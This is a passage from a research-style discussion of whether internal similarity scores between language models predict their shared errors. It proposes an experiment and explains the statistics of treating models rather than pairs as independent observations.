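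Two systems can fail together for reasons that even full access to their weights would not reveal. For example, two very different models that look up facts in the same faulty database may repeat the same false fact. Tieman and Markou argue that, for models acting as agents, researchers should compare the complete set-up, including instructions, memory and tools.

### An experiment that would show real value

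To show that an internal score helps, researchers would have to use it to predict shared errors that they couldn't predict as well without it:

1. Choose a few dozen capable, finished language models, each with its own readout, from as many developers and base models as possible.
2. Fix the similarity measure, the layers and the probe set in advance. Calibrate the score against shuffled inputs and against untrained models of the same designs.
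3. Measure each pair's shared errors on separate tasks, using both error consistency and the rate of matching wrong answers, with corrections for chance and question difficulty.
4. Predict these shared errors without the internal score, from the models' accuracies, their known lineage and a measure based on outputs, such as Tieman and Markou's comparison of writing.
5. Add the internal score and see whether the predictions improve for models that played no part in fitting them.

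The fourth step matters because public facts about models already predict much of how often they fail together. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that the models' accuracies and whether they shared a developer explained 61% of the variation in how often pairs gave the same wrong answer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a longer list of facts explained 34%. An internal score could correlate strongly with shared errors and still predict them no better than these facts do.

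The analysis also has to treat models, rather than pairs, as the independent observations. A set of 38 models makes 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so one unusual model affects 37 results. If the 703 pairs were independent, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 1/√702, or 0.04, and a correlation of 0.2 would be very unlikely to be chance. If there were effectively only 38 independent observations, the standard error would be about 1/√37, or 0.16, and the same correlation could easily be chance. The actual standard error will usually lie between these two values.

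Tieman and Markou deal with this by resampling. They draw 38 models at random with replacement and recompute the correlation from the pairs among them, leaving out any pair of a model with itself. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the range of the middle 95% of the results. Models that share a base model aren't independent either, as Thakur and Khoury point out about their own benchmark, so resampling whole families would be safer.

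A correlation alone wouldn't be enough to support a claim of diversity, because it describes the whole range of similarity scores and the claim depends on the lowest ones. With 703 pairs, researchers could take the 35 least similar (5%) and report how many still share a lot of errors. This would estimate how often a low score is falsely reassuring.

Existing studies cover separate parts of this design. Tieman and Markou predicted shared wrong answers on separate tasks, but they used text instead of internals and did not control for lineage. Potter and colleagues used an internal score and controlled for family, but they predicted success in cooperative games. Bo and colleagues correlated internal scores with error consistency, but they used refitted readouts and included untrained networks.

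Usama and Chang's data would support only a weak first version, because their main analysis covers 14 models. If the data amounted to only 14 independent observations, the standard error would be about 0.28, and only a correlation above roughly 0.5 would be distinguishable from chance. ReSi's correlations were rarely that high, even for models that differed only in their random seed.
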